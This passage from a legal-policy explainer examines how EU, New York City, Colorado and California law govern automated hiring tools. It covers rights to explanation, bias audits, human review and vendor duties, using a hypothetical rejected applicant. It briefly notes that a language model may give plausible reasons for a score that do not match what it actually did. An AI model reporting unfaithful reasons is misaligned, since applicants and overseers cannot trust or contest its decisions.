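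The vendor could reply that the employer chose the weights and the threshold, whereas SCHUFA controlled its whole calculation. It might also claim to be only a processor acting on the employer's instructions, unlike SCHUFA, which was a controller that passed its scores to other controllers. If Marta's vendor is a processor, the haulage company is the controller for both the score and the rejection, so the company owes her the explanation and has to obtain the details through its contract with the vendor. The ICO's audits showed, however, that a vendor that calls itself a processor may not be one.

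The result is less certain when recruiters use a ranked list with no cutoff, because a high rejection rate among low scorers may not show that recruiters relied on the score. Suppose recruiters reject 597 of 600 low-scoring applicants, or 99.5%, which is similar to the banks' "almost all cases". If the company can interview only 1% of all applicants, even a useless score would be followed by rejection about 99% of the time. The Court set no percentage. To show that recruiters draw strongly on the score, Marta would need to know whether they opened low-scoring applications and how they treated similar applicants with higher scores, and only the employer's records could supply those facts.

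On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner treated it as relevant beyond lending and published an opinion on what it meant for AI applications, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

Even if Article 22 applies, the haulage company could argue that automated rejection is necessary for entering into an employment contract. This argument is stronger with 10,000 applicants than with fifty. If the argument succeeded, Marta would keep her rights to an explanation and to human intervention, so the company would have to be ready for requests from thousands of rejected applicants.

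### What an explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit was very good, so it did not explain the refusal. A court in Vienna suspected that the agency had used a different profile.

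The Vienna court appointed an expert to establish what the agency should disclose. He listed the customer's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

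The Court ruled that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. It based this partly on the article's purpose, because people who don't understand the reasons for a decision can't effectively contest it under Article 22. The explanation must therefore be concise and intelligible, and make clear which of their data the software used and how.

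A complex formula alone does not satisfy this requirement, and neither does a detailed description of every step. A company also cannot refuse to explain because its system is complicated. For a profile like this one, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how much a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like telling Joanna, the applicant in an earlier section, that she would have passed with one more skill.

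For Marta, a useful explanation might be: "The software recorded three months of payroll work and gave you 60 for experience. With six years it would have given you 90." Under the weights used earlier, her total would then have been

0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 77

She would see that the software had misread her CV and that she had missed an interview because of the error, which she could not have learned from the formula alone. She could also request the recorded dates under the general right in Article 15 to a copy of her data, which the Court distinguished from the right to an explanation of the logic.

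The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. If Dun & Bradstreet had used one calculation for the phone company and described another to the customer, it would have to explain the difference. A vendor whose language model writes plausible reasons after producing a score would face the same objection unless it could show that those reasons matched what the model did. The tests described earlier can show this for a past decision only if the vendor still has the same model version, prompt and settings.

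The judgment leaves vendors some choice over which counterfactuals to report and sets no rule for choosing. But a vendor that told Joanna only about the missing skill would find that hard to defend, because it would keep her from contesting the penalty for her career gap.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Vendors argue that if they disclosed their methods, competitors could copy a scoring method that took years to develop, and applicants could game the tool. Uber and Ola made the second argument about fraud detection.

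The copying argument has some basis even when a company explains only individual results. Joanna's score depended on a constant and three weights, so the formula had four unknown numbers. Four applicants who compared their scores and the facts the software had recorded about them could usually work out the whole formula. A large model would be much harder to reconstruct this way.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court said that trade secrets deserve protection but do not justify refusing all information. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed material to a court or to the data protection authority, whose staff have a duty of professional secrecy. The court or authority then weighs the competing interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does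 not allow this, because a national law cannot decide the outcome of the weighing in advance.

Judge Smith's remedy in the Houston case was to stop using the secret score. Under the European procedure, the employer can keep using the tool while an official examines the secret material. The applicant may never see the material herself, so she has to trust the official's competence. Rothstein's experience in Houston suggests that an authority would need data, working software and specialist staff as well as documents. *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, raises open questions about how companies should refer secrets to an authority and how much this will burden regulators.

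The Court of Justice did not discuss gaming, but the explanation it suggested, how different data would change the result, would help applicants do it. The risk depends on the type of data. An employer can check whether someone spent six years in payroll, and no one is harmed if applicants respond to the rule by gaining real experience. Wording is much easier to manipulate. But keeping a tool's method secret does little to prevent that, since ChatGPT raised scores in Privacy International's test using only the public job advert.

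Uber had a stronger case for keeping the exact limit secret, because a fraudster who knows the limit can stay just below it. But a company can tell a driver which pattern triggered the rule in their case without publishing the limit.

### Enforcement and proposed changes

A right to an explanation is of limited use to a job applicant if it takes years to enforce, because the employer will have filled the job by then. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken Article 15. The ruling became final, but the Vienna city authorities refused to enforce it because they thought the company had disclosed enough. The customer sued again, and the Court of Justice gave its interpretation in February 2025, more than five years after the first ruling.

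Drivers are now using Article 22 to challenge pay as well as dismissals. In a collective action begun in 2026, the foundation Stichting WIE International accuses Uber of setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without human involvement, according to the court-register extract *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*. The foundation seeks damages for drivers who have used the app since December 2020 in six EU countries and the UK. In a preliminary analysis, economists hired by the foundation estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset now earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year.

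The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package published in November 2025. The package covered the GDPR and the AI Act, but legislators split off the AI Act changes because of approaching deadlines, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains. (The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, which a later section covers.) The GDPR proposal would make clear that an automated decision can meet the conditions of Article 22 even if a person could have made it instead. This would help an employer argue that automated screening is necessary, even though a recruiter can almost always be paid to read the applications.

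EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. In February 2026, the member states' governments discussed a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft of the first compromise no longer contained the change to Article 22. The governments and the European Parliament must agree on a final text before any amendment can become law.

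## What New York City's bias audits reveal about a tool

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening job applicants or candidates for promotion with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The law requires statistics on how groups of applicants fare, whereas European law gives a rejected applicant a right to an explanation of her own case.

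The employer must make sure the audit happens. The vendor has no duty under the law, although it can hire an auditor and share the results with its customers. The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the vendor or the employer. Auditors need no licence or approval from the city. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the results on its website.

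Employers must tell applicants who live in the city that they will use a tool, and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess, at least ten business days in advance. A general notice on the employer's careers page is enough. The notice must also explain how to request an alternative selection process. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) calls this a right to "opt out", but the city's rules do not require the employer to offer an alternative. The law does not entitle applicants to see their scores or learn why the tool rejected them.

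### Selection rates and impact ratios

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. A group's selection rate is the number of its members who advance divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply to the haulage company:

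| | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 21 | 21% | 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70 |

US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the haulage company could publish its ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, though it would still have to obey anti-discrimination law.

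The auditor calculates these ratios for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The audit does not cover age or disability, so it would not help test the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday*.

If the tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women's selection rate is a quarter of men's.

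### What a group statistic can establish

If the vendor replaced its scoring model with a lottery that picked exactly 30% of every group, every impact ratio would be 1.00, and the published audit would show no disparity between groups. But the tool would ignore Marta's CV, and nobody could give her a reason for her rejection because there would be none.

An impact ratio of 1 therefore means only that groups advanced at the same rate in the data the auditor used. The tool could still misread CVs, reject people without a sound reason or fail to identify good payroll administrators. To find out, someone has to examine individual decisions and check the scores against how well people do the job.

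A low ratio may reflect a biased tool, a difference in the applicants' qualifications, or chance. In one of the city's worked examples, three of 12 Asian women score above the median, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.33. If one more had scored above it, the ratio would have been 0.44.

The statistic is still useful. If the parser often misreads CVs with career breaks, and more women than men have them, tracing one woman's rejection would uncover what looks like an isolated error, but the selection rates could show that women as a group were selected less often. An auditor can calculate these rates without the vendor's code, which avoids much of the argument over trade secrets. The employer must also publish them, whereas Workday could keep its internal bias tests privileged.

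### Where the data come from

An audit normally has to use historical data, meaning records from employers' actual use of the tool. The auditor may pool data from several employers, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Pooling gives the auditor larger groups to compare, but it can hide what happens at one employer:

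| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haulage company | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Other employers | 450 of 900 | 475 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 |

The haulage company advanced men at twice the rate of women, but could post the pooled figures on its website.

Pooling makes real audits hard to interpret too. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found that audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably included results from the same underlying analyses. Readers often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

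Auditors may use test data when there is too little historical data, but the city has set no standards for test data. About 16% of the audit reports relied on it. In some cases the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results had no clear connection to how the tool treats people.

Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and the city does not let auditors infer it. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants. They calculated how far the missing people could change each result. If *x* applicants are unknown, the lowest possible selection rate for a group is

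number selected / (number who applied + *x*)

This assumes that all the unknown applicants belonged to that group and that the tool rejected all of them. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, and the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown. The published ratio for women is 0.90, but it could be as low as (45/120) / 0.50 = 0.75. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios the researchers could test might be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

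Auditors also depend on vendors and employers for access. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), the rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor could calculate every required ratio from a spreadsheet of outcomes without running the software, so the result would depend on the quality of the spreadsheet. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which auditors described serious difficulty getting the data they needed. The employer may also limit the data to one region or period, though the summary should explain why.

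### How discretion takes a tool outside the law

The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, such as a recruiter's judgment. With three criteria, for example, a tool is covered if its score counts for 40% of the decision and the other two count for 30% each, but not if all three count equally. A 2022 draft also included using the output to "modify" a human conclusion, but the final rule dropped that word.

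In Marta's case, the haulage company rejects everyone who scores below 70 without opening their applications. It relies on the score alone, so it needs an audit. If it removed the threshold and told recruiters to consider the score, the CV and the cover letter equally, the tool would no longer be covered on paper, even if recruiters still worked down the list from the highest score.

The exemption is defensible because a tool has less influence, and an audit of its scores matters less, when a recruiter reads every application and often disagrees with the score. But each employer decides for itself whether it qualifies, and the law does not require it to file its reasoning with the city. An employer can conclude that it is exempt because its recruiters review every application, or merely because it has a policy of "human discretion," even though writing the policy takes far less work than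 doing the review.

The definition gives employers a reason not to measure how their recruiters use the tool, because a record showing that they almost always follow the score could be evidence that the tool is covered. Asking recruiters would not reliably show how much they rely on the score either, since participants in the Washington experiment followed recommendations that they said had not been important to them.

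The law also leaves out tools that search for people who have not applied for the job, which probably exempts Workday's Fetch feature.

### What employers published

An early study by Wright and colleagues in 2024, as summarised by Gerchick and colleagues, found only 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because nobody outside a company can tell whether a missing audit breaks the law or means the company considers its tool exempt. Of the 386 impact ratios in the audit reports, 96% were above 0.8.

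Gerchick and colleagues later found 116 audits in 44 reports by 31 organisations. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published an audit. According to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies have an applicant tracking system, but many such systems may not score applicants in a way the law covers, so the gap does not measure how many companies broke the law. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a follow-up in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year that an employer keeps using the tool. For 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, even though the law requires employers to publish it.

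Just over half of the audits, 53%, included at least one ratio below 0.8. That sounds much worse than the earlier finding, but the two are compatible because each audit can contain 23 ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 61% of complete audits would include at least one:

1 − 0.96²³ ≈ 0.61

The low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. These comparisons often involve small groups. An employer that wants to know whether a low ratio is due to chance would have to look at the numbers used to calculate it and see whether it recurs the next year.

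Some auditors drew conclusions their results did not support. One declared that tools had "passed" even when it did not know the race or sex of most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

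Better call routing would solve only part of the problem. The city asks people who complain for the name and type of the tool, but the notice to applicants does not have to name it. An applicant who received no notice may not know that a tool was used. Mobley could not at first identify the tool he blamed.

The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data used and how results were posted. These violations are unproven, and one company may account for several. The department had taken the 32 names from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by Cornell University and the ACLU, so it could not have found an employer that had failed to publish a required audit.

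The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve its handling of complaints, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. But according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a way to find violations that no one had complained about.

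The penalties are large enough to matter if the city imposes them. A first violation costs up to $500, each later one costs between $500 and $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 100 days could owe up to $149,000. The chance of an inspection matters as much as the size of the fine to an employer deciding whether to call its tool exempt.

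### Changes in 2026

The requirements of Local Law 144 appear to have stayed the same in 2026, but enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a larger budget and more staff, and that algorithmic decision-making was among Levine's early priorities. No major case under the hiring law appears to have followed by late November. Through the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

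A December 2025 amendment to New York State's Human Rights Law could make the published ratios more important. It states expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effect, even without intent. This largely confirms what the state's courts already accepted, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An employer that publishes a low ratio and changes nothing may have to show that the tool is related to the job and that no less discriminatory method would serve the same business need. The figure would help rejected applicants, but the legal risk gives employers another reason to decide that their tools are exempt.

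### The law as a first step

Defenders of the law can argue that it produced public figures on tools that outsiders previously knew almost nothing about. Even its critics depend on those figures, since Gerchick and colleagues could not have found the random scores or the repeated results if employers had published no audits. Many of the faults they found could be fixed without abandoning the approach. For example, they propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that auditors measure disparities across the whole range of scores.

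Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) take a similar view in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Their company, Eticas, built software to help employers comply, and they present the problems they ran into as lessons for other cities and states.

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes Connecticut's 2026 law as building on laws such as New York City's Local Law 144, but the Connecticut law does not require bias audits. Employers will have to tell applicants the tool's trade name and the sources of its data, which would help someone like Mobley identify the software. Legislators removed a provision from earlier versions that would have made employers state the main reasons for an adverse decision.

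## What the EU, Colorado and California require of vendors and employers

New York City's law requires statistics about groups of applicants. Newer rules in the EU, Colorado and California also cover individual decisions, including what a vendor must tell the employer, what the employer must tell a rejected applicant, and when a person must reconsider the decision. Most of these duties have not taken effect. Colorado's act and California's privacy rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027, and the EU AI Act's main duties for hiring tools apply from December 2027.

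### What the EU AI Act asks of vendors and employers

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies most of its requirements only to "high-risk" systems, which it lists by use in Annex III. These include tools for filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, and monitoring and evaluating staff. According to the Act's preamble, they are listed because they can affect people's careers and livelihoods and can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination.

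A tool on the list can avoid being classified as high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people. Using Marta's personal data to predict how well she would suit a job is profiling, so a tool that gives match scores is high-risk even if a recruiter makes every decision.

Most of the duties fall on the vendor, which the Act calls the "provider". Article 12 requires the software to be able to log events automatically for as long as the system is in use. The article lists the minimum contents of the log for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, but not for recruitment. The log must help people identify risks and monitor the system. An entry showing that version 3.2 processed Marta's application at 10:14 might be enough, even if it left out the parsed fields, the prompt and the model's reply. The vendor and the employer must each keep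 the logs they control for at least six months, so if an applicant complains in the eighth month, the logs may already have been deleted.

Article 13 requires the vendor to make the tool transparent enough for employers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the tool's accuracy and known limitations. If a "Low" label can mean either a poor match or a file the software could not read, the vendor would have to explain that.

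Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires vendors to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. The vendor can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the employer to take, so training material may meet part of this duty.

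Article 26 requires employers, which the Act calls "deployers", to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the tool and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must tell applicants when they use a high-risk tool to make or assist decisions about them, and must inform staff and their representatives before using one in the workplace. "Support" could include enough time, but the Act sets no minimum and does not require anyone to open every application.

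Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to ask an employer to explain a decision based on a high-risk tool's output, including the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The GDPR guarantees an explanation of the logic only for automated decisions, but Article 86 also covers decisions a recruiter makes using the tool's score. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

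The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for employment tools from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those duties are in Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which appears to have kept its original start date of 2 August 2026, so on a literal reading applicants already have the right. But the right applies only to high-risk tools, and the rules that classify them are in Chapter III, so an employer could argue that Article 86 has no effect until December 2027. No court appears to have decided the point. Even if applicants can ask now, vendors do not yet have to give employers the information needed for a good answer.

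The Act also exempts tools already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A vendor that releases a new version every month may not keep the exemption for long, but it is open to dispute which updates count as significant.

### Where a rented language model leaves gaps

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist of questions for developers. They deliberately chose a hard case, a recruitment system that parses CVs, scores applicants and produces shortlists using another company's language model without further training.

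The vendor of such a system is responsible for making the whole product comply, but its model supplier holds much of the technical information. The supplier can keep that information secret if the model is closed, and even if the model is open, the vendor can inspect the parameters but cannot read the reasons for a score from them. Article 53 of the Act requires model suppliers to provide some documentation, but Punzi and colleagues find that gaps may remain. The vendor may then lack the evidence it needs to show compliance, and the employer may struggle to oversee the tool.

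Article 13 requires the vendor to help the haulage company interpret Marta's score of 68, including her 60 for experience. Without the model supplier's help, the vendor can explain the scale and the weights. It can also score the same CVs repeatedly, as Privacy International did, and report how much the results vary. But it needs the supplier to tell it what data the model was trained on and what changed in the latest version.

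Article 14 is harder to satisfy if the recruiter sees only a score and a paragraph of reasons, because those reasons may not be the actual basis for the score. The recruiter can still disregard the score if she has Marta's CV and time to read it.

The checklist itself is still unproven. Punzi and colleagues illustrate it with a simplified example and leave empirical evaluation to later work.

### Colorado's act and its rules

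Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 replaces a broader 2024 AI law that never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new bill on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's bill page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The act applies to technology that "materially influences" important decisions, including those about jobs, loans and housing. It covers employees as well as applicants.

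The Senate's version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires vendors, or "developers", to give employers a description of the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data and limitations. Vendors must also provide instructions for monitoring the tool and for human review, and tell employers about significant updates. The House amended the bill again before the governor signed it, but the official summary of the final act describes the same main duties.

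A firm that makes a component for such tools can also count as a developer, unless another company built the component into a hiring tool without the firm's knowledge. The parsing firm in Marta's case would probably be covered, because it sells its software for CVs. The August draft of the implementing rules (the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026)) would require a vendor that builds on other firms' technology to try to obtain their documentation and pass it on. This would pass general documentation down the chain of firms that handled Marta's application, but not the record of what each firm's software did with her CV.

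The vendor's duties apply only if it sold or marketed the tool for this kind of decision. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns in *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) that individual recruiters may use general chatbots such as ChatGPT on their own initiative. If they rank applicants with a chatbot, their employer could owe applicants the full set of notices while no vendor owes the employer any documentation.

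The Colorado Department of Law, headed by the state's attorney general, proposed the rules on 11 August 2026. It published an interim draft on 6 October, after receiving more than sixty comments (Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026)), and adopted the rules on 19 November. They become final 20 days after publication.

Enforcement may start after the act takes effect. The AI company xAI is challenging the act in federal court, and a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's motion. xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to file that motion and may decide not to, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

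### Proving that the score did not matter

Employers in New York City decide whether their recruiters rely on a tool enough for the law to apply. Under Colorado's adopted rules, by contrast, a rank, score, classification or recommendation is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding (quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiter's newsletter).

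An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Decisions that went against the tool also count as evidence. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but she can probably rebut it if she has evidence of her review. A manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list cannot rebut the presumption.

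This presumption fits the experimental evidence better than a rule that accepts recruiters' own accounts. Unlike New York City's definition, it also gives employers a reason to record disagreements with the tool.

The rules also cover output that filters or narrows the information people consider, according to Barnes & Thornburg. Evidence that a company interviewed ten finalists carefully would not help with applicants the manager never considered, such as Marta, whom the threshold removed.

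An employer that decides it could rebut the presumption may still treat the tool as outside the act and not send the rejection notices that could prompt applicants to complain. Nobody then tests the employer's evidence unless the attorney general investigates.

### What the rejection notice must contain

An employer that rejects an applicant after using a covered tool must send her a notice within 30 days. The notice must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, explain her rights and include instructions for requesting more information. On request, she can learn the tool's name, version and vendor, and the types and sources of personal data it used, as far as the vendor has supplied those details. Mobley had to sue before he could find out which Workday product might have assessed him.

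The August draft went further than the bill, requiring the employer to state the principal reasons for the rejection, so a reference to "internal standards" would not be enough. If the reasons included a score, the employer had to disclose the score and identify the personal data behind it. Marta's notice might read, "The software scored you 68, below our minimum of 70, partly because it recorded three months of payroll work," and she would immediately see the parsing error.

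National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026) reports that an employer would also break the draft rules if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons or how the tool had used the applicant's data. In effect, the draft requires faithful explanations. A simple formula can meet that requirement, but an employer whose tool asks a language model for a score and a paragraph of reasons would need evidence that the stated reasons are the real ones. Such evidence is hard to produce for a single applicant, as an earlier section showed. Under the draft, vendors would also have to include instructions, "as appropriate", for determining the main factors behind an output, but a vendor probably cannot write reliable instructions for a model whose reasoning it cannot trace.

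The bill also lets an employer withhold trade secrets if it tells the applicant that it has done so. Under the August draft, a vendor that withheld information from the employer had to cite its legal authority and still provide enough information in another form to meet its duties. Colorado has no equivalent to the European procedure in which an official examines the disputed material.

### Correction and human review on request

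A rejected applicant can ask for her personal data and have factual errors corrected. The act, as quoted by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, also lets her ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration of the consequential decision, to the extent commercially reasonable".

The Colorado General Assembly's text of 6 May defines meaningful human review as review by someone with authority to "approve, modify, or override a consequential decision". The reviewer must also meet four conditions:

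- she "considers relevant, available primary evidence";
- she "is trained to conduct the review";
- she "does not default to the system output";
- she has enough information to understand the output's intended use, material limitations, categories of inputs and principal factors.

The first condition would help Marta most. Her original CV, unlike the parser's version, is primary evidence, so a reviewer who followed the definition would find the six years of payroll work. The third condition is the hardest to check, because a confirmed rejection looks the same whether the reviewer thought about it carefully or just accepted the score. An employer could learn more from many cases, for instance by checking whether its reviewers ever change a decision.

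According to Staney, the adopted rules require the employer to confirm a request for human review within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in it. If the haulage company used all the time available and Marta asked for a review the day she received her notice, she would get the notice on day 30 and the result on day 75. The job could well have gone to someone else by then, and nothing in the bill or the quoted rules guarantees her another one.

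According to *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (National Law Review, 2026), whether a review is "commercially reasonable" under the adopted rules depends on factors that include the potential harm to the person, the cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. An employer that refuses a review must support its refusal with specific evidence, which should make the right to a review harder to avoid.

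The time employers spend on reviews depends mainly on how many rejected applicants request one. Suppose 10,000 people apply for 100 places and each review takes half an hour. The employer needs 99 hours if 2% of the 9,900 rejected applicants request a review and 990 hours if 20% do. Spending five minutes reading every application at the start would take only 833 hours. Employers told the ICO that applicants in the UK rarely questioned decisions, but Colorado's notices may lead to more requests.

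The bill requires vendors and employers to keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years. For an employer, these may include version identifiers and changelogs, but the bill does not expressly require anyone to keep the score, the prompt or the parsed CV. Without these, an employer would have trouble proving that its stated reasons were accurate, so the duty to give reasons may do more than the record-keeping clause to make employers keep them.

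Marta could not sue under the act herself, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030 the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed. The act does allocate fault between vendors and employers in discrimination lawsuits under existing law, an issue also raised in *Mobley v. Workday*. According to a cover letter from the Department of Law, cited by Mondaq, the act does not apply to state and local governments. Teachers in a position like Houston's would probably still have to rely on the Constitution.

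### California's three sources of rules

California's privacy agency has written rules on automated decisions under the state's consumer privacy act, which also protects applicants and employees. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, the day Colorado's act takes effect. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes in *A view from DC* that the two have "vastly different thresholds". California's rules apply only to businesses covered by the privacy act, mainly large companies and those that handle a lot of personal data, and only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

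A business stays outside the rules if the person deciding knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions resemble the ICO's test for meaningful human involvement. The haulage company does not meet them, because nobody opens applications that score below its threshold of 70. A recruiter who reads every CV with the score beside it would probably meet them even if the score influenced her, which Colorado's act would presume.

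If the rules apply, the employer must give notice before using the tool. Afterwards the applicant can ask how the tool processed her information and how the employer used the result, though the employer can withhold trade secrets. She also has a right to opt out, but the employer can refuse if it uses the tool only to assess people's ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The employer can also refuse if it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The rules therefore encourage human review but don't guarantee it to every rejected applicant.

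The rules of California's Civil Rights Council, in force since 1 October 2025, explain how existing anti-discrimination law applies to automated systems in employment. They require employers to keep personnel records for four years, including the data used in or resulting from an automated decision system. This comes closer to requiring a decision record than anything in the AI Act or the Colorado bill. The rules do not entitle a rejected applicant to see the data, but it should still exist if she sues.

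The same rules make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim or defence. An employer that wants to rely on good test results would have to present them, and could then struggle to keep the rest of the testing privileged, as Workday has so far done.

The third source is SB 947, a California bill on discipline and dismissal. The legislature approved it and sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom by early September 2026, and it binds employers only if he signed it. The bill would prohibit employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Employers that relied primarily on one would have to provide human review, notice and access to data, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). A person would have to review and corroborate the decision, and the worker could ask to see the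 data behind it, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), a news report republished by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

"Corroborate" suggests more than approval. A manager who only reads that a driver's productivity score is low has not corroborated the score, but one who checks the delivery records might have. The bill would not help Marta, because it does not cover hiring. In 2025, Newsom vetoed SB 7, a broader version that did cover hiring.

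### Objections about cost and vagueness

In his 2025 veto message, Newsom objected that SB 7 "imposes unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", as HR Dive reported. SB 947 partly addresses this objection by applying only to dismissal and discipline, but it leaves out hiring, where employers use these tools on the most people.

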